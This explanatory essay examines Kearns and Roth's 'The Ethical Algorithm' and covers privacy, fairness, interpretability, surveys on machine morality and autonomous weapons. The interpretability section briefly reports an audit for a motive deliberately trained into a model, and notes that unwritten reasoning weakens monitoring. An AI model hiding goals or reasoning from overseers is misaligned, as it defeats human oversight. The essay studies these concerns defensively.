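# Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth on Interpretability, Machine Morality and the Singularity in "The Ethical Algorithm"

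## The book's test: can a value be defined precisely enough to put in code?

*The Ethical Algorithm* (Oxford University Press, 2019) is a book for general readers about building social values, such as privacy and fairness, into software that makes decisions about people. Its authors, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, are computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who work on the theory of machine learning. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) describes their recent work with AI tools that write out the proofs. The book begins with privacy and fairness, then turns to apps whose users get in one another's way and to false findings in science. The last main chapter, "Risky Business", covers subjects that Kearns and Roth thought were not ready for the same treatment. These include interpretability (how well a given person can understand a model or one of its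 decisions), morality, and the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines that design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The treatment starts from a demand: state the value exactly enough that a program could measure it and enforce it.

In *To Improve Algorithms, Embed Human Principles Into Code*, an excerpt from the book, Kearns and Roth (2019) explain why they make this demand of algorithms but not of hammers. They argue that we can blame a hammer's misuse on whoever swings it, while with machine learning it is usually much harder to find the person at fault. In a talk on November 6, 2019, at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Kearns gave the example of a mortgage lender. Nobody at the lender writes the rule for who gets a loan. Engineers feed records of past loans to a learning algorithm, which searches a huge space of possible models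 (decision rules) for the one that scores best on an objective function, nearly always a count of wrong predictions. The engineers understand every step of this, but they cannot tell whether the model will turn away creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones until they run it.

The example illustrates the book's central premise that learning algorithms are, in words AI and Faith's *Book Reviews* takes from the book, "good at optimizing what you ask them to optimize". A designer can't count on them to provide a benefit that the objective leaves out or to avoid a harm that nobody ruled out. During the southern California wildfires of late 2017, Waze and Google Maps directed fleeing drivers toward the danger because the roads there were empty. Kearns described another case to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. A company built a model to decide which patients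 needed care and used past health spending as a stand-in for ill health. Disadvantaged patients had spent less because they had poorer access to doctors, so the model ranked them as less in need.

### Define, constrain, measure

The book's remedy is to define the value, constrain the algorithm to respect it, and then measure how much performance is lost. Kearns illustrated this in the talk with an invented college that uses school grades and SAT scores to predict which applicants will succeed. For the majority of applicants, one diagonal line separates most successes from most failures. A much smaller group is slightly better qualified but has systematically lower SAT scores, because its families cannot pay for coaching and repeat attempts. A separate line for this group would divide its successes from its failures perfectly. If the college instead trains a single model on everyone to minimize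 total errors, the line is placed to fit the majority, and the model rejects every qualified applicant from the smaller group.

One possible definition of unfairness is the gap between the two groups' false rejection rates. A group's false rejection rate is the share of its applicants who would have succeeded that the model rejects. In the example, the gap is close to 100 percentage points. Under the constraint, the algorithm must find the line with the fewest errors among all lines whose gap is at most some limit g, which might be 1, 5 or 15 points. Repeating the search for many values of g gives a curve that measures the trade-off between error and unfairness. Kearns showed such curves for three real data sets, one of them on criminal reoffending. He told the audience that choosing a point on the curve is "where science has to stop and policy has to start."

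On Carnegie Council's *Carnegie New Leaders Podcast* (2019), Kearns called the first of the three steps, definitional thinking, "the hard part" and said that changing the code afterwards is often fairly straightforward.

### A definition that works

Privacy is the book's best case of a value that can be defined precisely, though two bad definitions came first. The first is anonymization, which means deleting names and blurring details. It fails because the released data can be matched with other data sets. Gossett (2021), in *Book Reviews*, retells the standard counterexample. In the mid-1990s Massachusetts released the medical records of its state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter rolls for $20, matched them against the records and other public data, and sent the governor his own file.

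The second bad definition is too strict. It requires that no one ever be harmed by a study that uses their data. Kearns's example is a smoker in 1950 who lets doctors include his record in a study of smoking and lung cancer. The study finds a link, and his insurer, which knows he smokes, raises his premiums. The definition would have ruled out one of the most useful studies in medicine, yet his record hardly affected the result, since any large enough set of patients would have shown the same link.

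Differential privacy, which a group of computer scientists proposed in 2006, builds on that observation. It compares two runs of the same analysis, one with a person's record and one without, and requires every possible result to be nearly as likely in one run as in the other. "Nearly as likely" means that the two probabilities differ by at most a fixed factor, and a factor closer to 1 means more privacy.

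Randomized response, a polling technique from the 1960s, is one way an analysis can meet such a requirement. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people cheat on their taxes. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and says yes for heads or no for tails, whatever the truth.

Someone whose true answer is yes will therefore say yes with probability 3/4 (1/2 from the honest branch and 1/4 from the second flip). Someone whose true answer is no will say yes with probability 1/4. If a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of recorded yeses is

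m = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

The pollster solves this for p and gets p = 2m − 1/2. If 35% of the answers are yes, then about 20% of people cheat. The pollster still learns little about any one person, because a cheat is only three times as likely as an honest taxpayer to say yes, and an honest taxpayer is only three times as likely as a cheat to say no. That factor of 3 is the privacy guarantee, and it holds whatever p is and whatever else a snoop knows about the respondent.

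The loss of accuracy can also be calculated. Doubling m doubles its sampling error, and at p = 0.20 the poll needs between five and six times as many respondents to be as accurate as a poll of people who told the truth. A first coin that landed heads nine times in ten would reduce this to about 1.4 times as many, but it would raise the factor from 3 to 19. Kearns calls this kind of setting a knob. The mathematics doesn't determine where to set it, and he thinks that is right, because medical records call for more noise than a phone's statistics on app use.

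Even this definition covers only part of what people mean by privacy. In the podcast, Kearns brought up the Golden State Killer, whom investigators traced after his relatives uploaded their own DNA to a genealogy site. A guarantee about one person's record doesn't protect that person when other people's records contain much of the same information.

### Fairness, where good definitions collide

With fairness, the difficulty begins with choosing a definition. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that gave judges an estimate of how likely a prisoner was to reoffend. Among people who did not go on to commit crimes, the tool had labeled Black people high-risk much more often than white people. The company replied that its tool was fair because its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Roth told Knowledge at Wharton that the dispute led researchers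 to prove that no tool can, in general, satisfy both definitions of fairness at once.

An invented example shows why. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 will reoffend in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of future reoffenders, and its high-risk label is right 80% of the time. It flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, so it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people who won't reoffend (20%). It flags 20 in the second group, of whom 16 reoffend, so it wrongly labels 4 of the 80 who won't (5%). This gap arises without cheating or errors in the data. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, equalizing the rates of false labels means giving up equality in either the share of reoffenders caught or the share of high-risk labels that are right.

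A limit on racial disparity doesn't cover gender, and a model that satisfies it may discriminate more by gender than before. The usual definitions of fairness also protect only groups, not individuals. In a joint interview, Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024), Kearns pointed out that the only consolation for a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly rejects is that creditworthy people in other groups are wrongly rejected at the same rate. He thought most people would find such definitions "necessary, but not sufficient".

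### Shades of gray

In the November 2019 talk, Kearns showed a slide that listed the values in shades of gray, with darker shades for those on which researchers had made more scientific progress. Privacy was the darkest. Fairness came next, and he expected it always to be messier than privacy because several competing definitions will have to coexist. Accountability, interpretability and morality were lighter still. He said the singularity was on the slide too, but "you can't see it because it's so light".

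The shade of each entry shows how much is known about it, not how much it matters. Kearns said, "We don't think that any of these are less interesting or less important." He and Roth judged the shades informally, and they had done much of their own research on the two darkest entries, though practice at the time supported their judgment of those two. Apple was already collecting app statistics with differential privacy, and the US Census Bureau had committed to it for the 2020 census. By contrast, Roth told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be skeptical of companies that rushed fairness measures into use.

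### Will people agree on the definitions?

The reviewer for AI and Faith came away "unconvinced that humans can come to consensus, much less on quantitative moral definitions". Kearns and Roth partly concede this, counting the search for "quantitative definitions of social values that many of us can agree on" among the greatest challenges. Kearns had some early evidence of such disagreement. In the spring of 2019, he and colleagues showed people pairs of criminal records from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two individuals were similar enough to count as equally risky. He had not finished the analysis when he described it, but the answers clearly differed, and some people held notions of fairness so strict that enforcing them would greatly reduce accuracy. He called the definitions in the research literature "received wisdom", meaning that somebody decides which group needs protection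 and what counts as harm to it.

Kearns came closest to replying when a member of the same audience asked what would be left of an algorithm once its designers had added a constraint for every value. He answered that there might be nothing useful left. The book's title does not refer to a "master algorithm" that satisfies every norm at once. Scientists can make the trade-offs explicit and quantify them, and then the people with a stake in the matter have to choose.

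This answers only part of the objection. A curve improves the argument between people who disagree about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but people who disagree about what fairness is must first settle which curve to draw. The COMPAS dispute suggests that precision helps here too. Each side was right by its own measure, and people could discover that the two measures were incompatible only once both had been stated exactly.

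### After the lending model

Kearns and Roth had in mind models that make one narrow prediction. In a 2023 essay for Amazon, *Responsible AI in the generative era*, Kearns explained why fairness is harder to define for systems that produce open-ended text. A developer can require that a lending model's false rejection rates for men and women be within a percentage point of each other, train the model under that condition and audit the result. For a language model, the developer might require that stories about a Dr. Hanson use "he" and "she" equally often. The same rule should then presumably apply to nurses, pilots and carpenters. But it is less clear whether it should apply when the prompt gives Dr. Hanson a beard or concerns a player in the women's basketball league. A slightly cooler tone in passages about women is harder still to define and measure than pronoun use. Kearns expected the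 problem to ease as models were put to more specialized uses, because a narrower use makes it easier to specify the desired behavior.

The essay dates from ChatGPT's first year, but Kearns and Roth's later statements still agree with its diagnosis. After three years of advising Amazon's cloud business, they wrote in Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild* that mathematical definitions were relevant but "only one component" of the work. For instance, speech recordings carry no label for race, so the team also compared error rates across accents. In the 2024 interview, Roth said that goals had been easier to quantify when they wrote the book, and Kearns said that "we've lost some ground scientifically". Kearns gave the example of the guardrail model, a second model that monitors a chatbot's conversations and intervenes when it detects toxic text. He considered this a step backward from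 building the value into training.

By September 2025 Kearns had moved on to AI agents that book, buy and negotiate for their users. Amazon Science's *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI* describes a slightly different difficulty. Good formal languages already exist for telling an agent what it may do with accounts and passwords, but people cannot easily spell out their own "subjective common sense". Kearns uses locking doors as an example: he locks his house but not when he steps out to water the plants, and he sometimes leaves his office open and empty because he trusts the people on his floor. Roth has meanwhile worked on a way to depend less on any single system. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, including Roth, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a user can do about as well with several competing, misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned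 model, provided that some weighted mix of the models' goals comes close to the user's own.

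## Interpretability: what experiments on people can show

Interpretability depends on the reader, unlike differential privacy, which is a property of the analysis and holds whoever reads the results. A table of regression coefficients may be clear to a statistician but useless to someone whose loan application was rejected. According to the summary of "Risky Business" on the website Co-liberative Computing, interpretability is hard because it varies with what the audience understands and how complex the system is.

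People also want explanations for different purposes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, mention a regulator who asks why a lender turned someone down, a data scientist debugging a model, and a manager who relies on a model for a business decision. An explanation that helps one of them may not help the others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* similarly argues that the motives for wanting interpretable models vary so much across the research literature that the task "appears underspecified".

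### The algorithm, the model and the decision

A lender that promises to explain its system could mean the learning algorithm, the model or a single decision. The learning algorithm is usually easy to explain. Kearns told Knowledge at Wharton that the ones practitioners use are "short and simple". But publishing the algorithm would do little for a rejected applicant, because it describes how the lender searched for a rule but not the rule it found.

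The model is that rule, and it can be opaque even to its designer. If a programmer had written the lending rule by hand, Kearns said in his 2019 talk, the programmer could point to line 17, which rejects anyone who hasn't been in their current job long enough. The designer of a learned model has no such line and must run the model to find out what it does. In the Wharton interview, Roth imagined giving the applicant "the vector of a billion numbers that specify the model", which still wouldn't explain why the lender said no. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. Where they are, a lender could use a model small enough to read.

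For a single decision, a counterfactual explanation (a statement of which change to the input would have changed the outcome) avoids the need to describe the whole model. Suppose a lender approves an application when

0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt ≥ 2,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 12 scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so the lender refuses. With $5,000 more income the score would have been 2.0. With $4,000 less debt it would also have been 2.0. Both explanations are true, and so are mixtures of them, such as $2,500 more income and $2,000 less debt. Someone has to choose which to give, and the formula offers no help. An applicant with savings can act on the advice about debt this week, while one who is about to change jobs may prefer to hear about income.

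Neither explanation covers the whole model. An applicant who learns that an income of $65,000 would have been enough can't conclude that everyone who earns that much gets a loan. The lender would refuse a neighbor who earns $80,000 and owes $30,000, because that application scores only 3.2 − 1.5 = 1.7. In this toy case, the two explanations together would reveal the full rule to an applicant who knew it was a straight line in two inputs, since two points determine a line. Two explanations would not reveal the full rule of a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

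### Testing explanations on readers

If understanding depends on the reader, researchers have to measure it by testing readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this view. They hold that nobody can observe interpretability directly, but that an experimenter can vary how a model looks and record what people do with it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

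Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and it appeared either "clear", with its coefficients on the screen, or as a black box. All four versions made essentially the same predictions, so differences in behavior between these groups could only come from how the model was presented. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

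The last two apartments were chosen so that the model would price them too high. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

As expected, people who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although on ordinary apartments participants' own adjustments made their estimates worse than the model's. They said they were more confident in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Surprisingly, for the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not.

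A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results, except that the difference in confidence vanished. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the clear display no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. The researchers suspected information overload, in which people busy with coefficients overlooked the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the error when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when they saw one. That fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, since a warning about the exact problem might also have helped people who had trusted the clear model too much.

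The participants were laypeople who earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, and the model was linear. The researchers acknowledge that loan officers or doctors might behave differently. Transparency did help the researchers themselves, who could design the trap apartments only because they had seen from the coefficients how much a bathroom added to the predicted price.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people on tasks closer to the lending example. Participants either worked out a model's output for a given input or, knowing its original prediction, worked out what it would predict after a small change. The second task poses a counterfactual explanation as a question, such as whether a lender that refused an applicant with an income of 60 would approve the same applicant at 65. Accuracy fell as the number of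 operations needed to run the model rose. Both studies found that people can predict small models better than large ones. Only the apartment experiments also tested whether this makes people use a model more sensibly, and they found that it mostly didn't.

### Clear, convincing and wrong

In the apartment experiments, the screen showed the coefficients that made up the model, so the explanation necessarily matched what the model computed. Explanations of complex models often come from a separate procedure that produces a simplified account afterwards, and that account can be easy to follow but false.

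Suppose the lender's model also lowered the score for certain zip codes, but the lender's explanation mentioned only income and debt. Applicants could find the explanation clear and use it to predict most decisions correctly, even though it omitted what a regulator most needs to know. An experiment in which readers predict the model's outputs could expose the omission, but only if the test cases included applicants who were identical except for their zip codes. Asking readers whether they were satisfied with the explanation would not expose it.

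Research on neural networks currently faces this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods can likewise give plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks, which have not learned anything. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival accounts of what the network computes. That test is needed however many people find the explanation satisfying.

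### Inside large language models in 2026

The most ambitious answer to opacity is to break a neural network into understandable components and describe how they produce its behavior. This was for years the aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that the team had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating the model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had reported a similar change by their team at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

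Part of the motive is urgency. Developers often check a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and this works less well if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. The method starts with an activation, a long list of numbers that the model computes between reading words and producing new ones. Researchers train two copies of the model. One turns the activation h into a short written explanation. The other is given only the explanation and reconstructs the activation as ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two lists. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce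 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) convert this error into a score, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The score measures how much of the activation can be recovered from the text, not whether a person can understand it. In principle, the two copies could end up using a code that people can't read. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then add a penalty during the main training. A text with a good score can still contain false sentences. One explanation of a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the rhyme.

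The researchers therefore check explanations by other means. In the rhyme, the explanation suggested that the model had already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. This worked about half the time, and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence of faithfulness than a reader's approval, because the intervention changed what the model did. The method also helped researchers find faulty training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed first language. That led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

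Anthropic also tested whether the explanations help an auditor find a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but most audits still failed, and Anthropic treats the exercise as a toy case. The auditor was also an AI agent, so if interpretability depends on the reader, a human investigator might not succeed at the same rate.

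The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical for reading all of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model in training.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding how models work internally. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up too early on individual neurons. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that a neuron has one main job in roughly 90% of cases. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,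 Part 2*, found that interpretable neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviors, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to explain why millions of them together produced a particular answer.

On balance, this supports Kearns and Roth's decision in 2019 to rank interpretability below privacy and fairness. Researchers can do far more now than they could then, but they still have no measure of understanding as well established as differential privacy is for privacy. Differences between readers are also not the only obstacle, since even specialists cannot yet fully explain a large model. Anthropic made progress by optimizing something it could define exactly, the reconstruction of an activation, and hoping that true and readable explanations would result. They often do, but the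 invented white jacket is the kind of side effect that Kearns and Roth tell designers to expect when the objective leaves something out.

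## Machine morality: surveys, thought experiments and decisions kept for people

Even if everyone understood a model perfectly, someone would still have to decide how it should behave. In their chapter, Kearns and Roth ask which moral rules a machine should follow and which decisions no machine should make, however good its rules. The evidence on rules comes mostly from surveys, while the case for keeping some decisions for people is philosophical.

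### Forty million decisions about crashes

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in June 2016. It is a version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Visitors decide whether a self-driving car whose brakes have failed stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

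Visitors saw the dilemmas in sets of 13. One was entirely random, and the other twelve came from about 26 million possibilities and covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, people and pets, and more and fewer lives. The program also randomly varied whether a group was inside the car or on the road, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor mattered on its own.

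They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age the difference was 0.49. One of the two groups always died, so the probabilities add up to 1, and visitors therefore spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favored women, athletes and executives, but less strongly.

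Awad and colleagues then sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some former French territories. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one, where the preference for humans over pets was also weaker. Differences between individuals were smaller, and age, gender, income, education, politics and religion had little effect on the answers of the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire.

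### What a web survey can settle

With so many answers, random error is close to zero. But the visitors chose to take part, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. Suppose that one adult in twenty in some country visits the site, and that 75% of these visitors would spare the young. If the other adults are evenly divided, only about 51% of all adults in the country would spare the young.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and tell policymakers not to treat the data as definitive. They also found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States on an established survey of values, the more its Moral Machine answers differed too, with a correlation of 0.49. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be noise, though the correlation doesn't show what share of any population holds a given view.

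The format of the dilemmas is also a limitation. Visitors to the website knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car would have to work with probabilities. The website also had no button for "age should not count". People who believed that still had to choose a group, and their view could appear only as the lack of a pattern across many answers.

Even a perfect poll would not settle the moral question. When characters appeared alone, visitors spared criminals less often than dogs. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status people more strongly. A carmaker that programmed its cars to follow those answers would make them reproduce a society's inequality when choosing whom to spare.

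In 2017, Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. This conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the survey. Anyone who thinks the commission was wrong needs a reason why a child's life should come first, perhaps that a child has more years to lose. The popularity of the preference is not such a reason. Awad and colleagues argue, more practically, that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, and that a government that gives children no priority should prepare for a backlash when a car sacrifices some. That is a good argument for studying what the public will accept, but it doesn't show that a child's life should come first.

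In December 2019, Kearns said in Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019) that the Moral Machine's data was potentially very valuable. But he thought public debate about AI focused too much on "parlor games" like the trolley problem when there were "bigger, nearer-term problems", and he blamed this more on the media than on the Moral Machine. He would have preferred a survey about things algorithms were already doing, such as violating people's privacy.

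The Moral Machine researchers partly answer this by arguing that people need to agree in advance on what a car should do in such crashes, however rare they are. They add that cars also distribute risk on ordinary trips, when a death isn't inevitable. A car that moves away from a truck may be moving closer to a cyclist. This second argument is a much better reason to care about the ethics of self-driving cars, but it also supports Kearns's complaint, since the website asked only about deaths that were certain.

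### Turning judgments into constraints

Kearns and Roth had already tried a survey about a decision that algorithms do make. Kearns mentioned this study of paired criminal records in his talk before he had finished analyzing it. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) gives the results. The researchers showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The records listed sex, age, race, past offenses and the seriousness of the current charge, but not whether the person had gone on to reoffend. For each pair, the student said whether a model should treat the two people equally.

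The researchers gave no guidance on what fairness meant. A student could ignore race, or discount the criminal records of minority defendants on the grounds that the police watch minorities more closely.

Each "treat them equally" became a constraint on the model. If the model predicts that defendant A will reoffend with probability p(A) and defendant B with probability p(B), the constraint is

|p(A) − p(B)| ≤ γ.

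The algorithm then looks for the model that makes the fewest errors while satisfying every constraint the student chose. Suppose the most accurate model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. With γ = 0.1, the algorithm has to bring the two probabilities within 0.1 of each other, for example to 0.55 and 0.45. With γ = 1 the constraint has no effect, and with γ = 0 the probabilities must be identical. γ limits unfairness, as the cap on false rejections does in Kearns's college example, and varying it gives each student their own curve of error against unfairness.

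These curves differed greatly. With no constraints, the model was wrong 32% of the time, and the most demanding students' constraints raised this to about 50%. Other students' constraints allowed a large reduction in unfairness with a slight loss of accuracy. The model tended to lose more accuracy when students had marked more pairs, but the number of pairs only partly explained the differences. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, error rates still varied by almost 8 percentage points at γ = 0.3.

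A few judgments can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, partly because they form chains. If a student matches A with B and B with C, then at γ = 0 the model must also treat A and C identically, even if the student would have called that pair very different.

Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints, treating the students as a panel. The algorithm could then reach the original 32% error by violating the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

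Forty-three students at one university can't represent the public, and none of them had a stake in COMPAS. The researchers say that nobody should change the tool based on these results. The study shows that people can supply a usable definition of fairness without writing a formula or agreeing on one beforehand. Someone still has to decide whose judgments count. The pooled version gives a constraint more weight when more people support it, so a minority on the panel can lose, as it can in a poll.

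Meeting everyone's standards can also require larger changes to a model's scores than meeting any one person's. In an example from Shah's *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and the last two as well. Another requires the same of the middle two. A model can meet either standard without changing any score by more than 1/12. If it has to meet both, the first and last scores can be at most 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 apart, so at least one of them must move by 1/4 or more, three times as far as either standard requires alone.

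### Decisions that a perfect algorithm should not make

After Kearns's November 2019 talk, an audience member who worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about autonomous weapons, which use force without meaningful human control. Kearns replied that there may be decisions people don't want algorithms to make "even if they did them perfectly". He took the idea from *What Money Can't Buy*, in which the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel argues that markets have spread into areas of life where they don't belong.

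Sandel argues, in part, that selling a thing can change what it is. For example, if you found out that someone had paid a stranger to write and deliver an apology to you, you would have received less than an apology, even if every word was right. Kearns thought that many passages of Sandel's book would still make sense if a reader replaced "markets" with "algorithms" and "things that shouldn't be sold" with "decisions algorithms shouldn't make".

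He applied this to a drone that picks its targets without supervision and never harms a bystander. He thought using it might still be wrong, because only a human being can accept responsibility for killing another, so handing the decision to an algorithm changes its moral character. In the book's version, quoted in *Book Reviews*, only someone who can grasp the consequences "in a human way" should make the decision.

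This objection differs from the others to algorithms that Kearns and Roth discuss. When a lending model makes unfair decisions, a designer can try to fix them by adding a constraint. The objection to the perfect drone would remain whatever a designer added, because it isn't about which targets the drone picks.

### When the machine is more accurate

Kearns and Roth concede that if the algorithm is more accurate than the person, keeping the decision human "will result in the deaths of more innocent people". For example, if 100 strikes under human control kill ten civilians and 100 autonomous strikes would kill four, insisting on a human decision results in six more civilian deaths.

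At that point the argument is hard to defend as an absolute rule. The person who receives a bought apology loses out, but the civilians near a strike gain nothing from an officer understanding what was at stake. If people and machines were equally accurate, the moral loss could reasonably decide the question. It would have to be very large to outweigh six deaths, and Kearns did not explain in the talk why it would be.

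The premise about responsibility is also open to doubt. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be held responsible for what it does. The weapon does remove a person's attention to each killing, but requiring a human to approve every strike doesn't guarantee that attention. It is easy to write a program that waits for approval, but an officer who approves a target every few seconds satisfies the rule without weighing the decision.

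It may be harder in practice to hold anyone to account when an algorithm makes the decision. Kearns told Carnegie Council about two legal scholars who reviewed important American employment discrimination cases to ask whether the law would still work if an algorithm had made the decisions. They concluded that the law mostly assumes a human culprit, which would let a company deflect the blame. Their finding is a reason to rewrite the law, as they recommended, but it doesn't show that nobody can be responsible.

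Other arguments for human control depend on consequences. If autonomous weapons made strikes so cheap that an army carried out 300 instead of 100, four deaths per hundred strikes would mean twelve deaths, more than the original ten. A flaw in one model would also recur in every drone that used it. These worries are serious, but they are predictions that experience could prove wrong. Sandel's kind of argument was supposed to hold even for a machine that performed perfectly.

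So the argument is a reason to weigh something that accuracy figures leave out, and to demand strong evidence before giving up human control, but it does not rule out giving up that control. Kearns's position was somewhere between demanding strong evidence and ruling it out. He said he would "tread extremely carefully" with automated warfare even if algorithms were much better than people, and that he thought he agreed with the campaign, which wants a legal ban.

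A country that bans such weapons on its own may also face enemies that have them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, recalls that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if an adversary fielded them first. An international treaty would ease that problem, provided the major military powers joined and complied with it. On November 21, 2026, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers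 such as the United States and Russia.

Four days later, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI had publicly opposed this idea. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". His reason for keeping government in human hands resembles Kearns's reason for leaving the decision to kill to people.

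## The singularity: a theoretical argument set against present harms

Kearns and Amodei both assume that people will be able to choose which decisions to keep for themselves. Toward the end of the book, Kearns and Roth discuss an old argument that people might lose that choice.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, the smarter machines would find further improvements, and they would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a hypothetical point at which technological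 progress becomes incomprehensible. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity.

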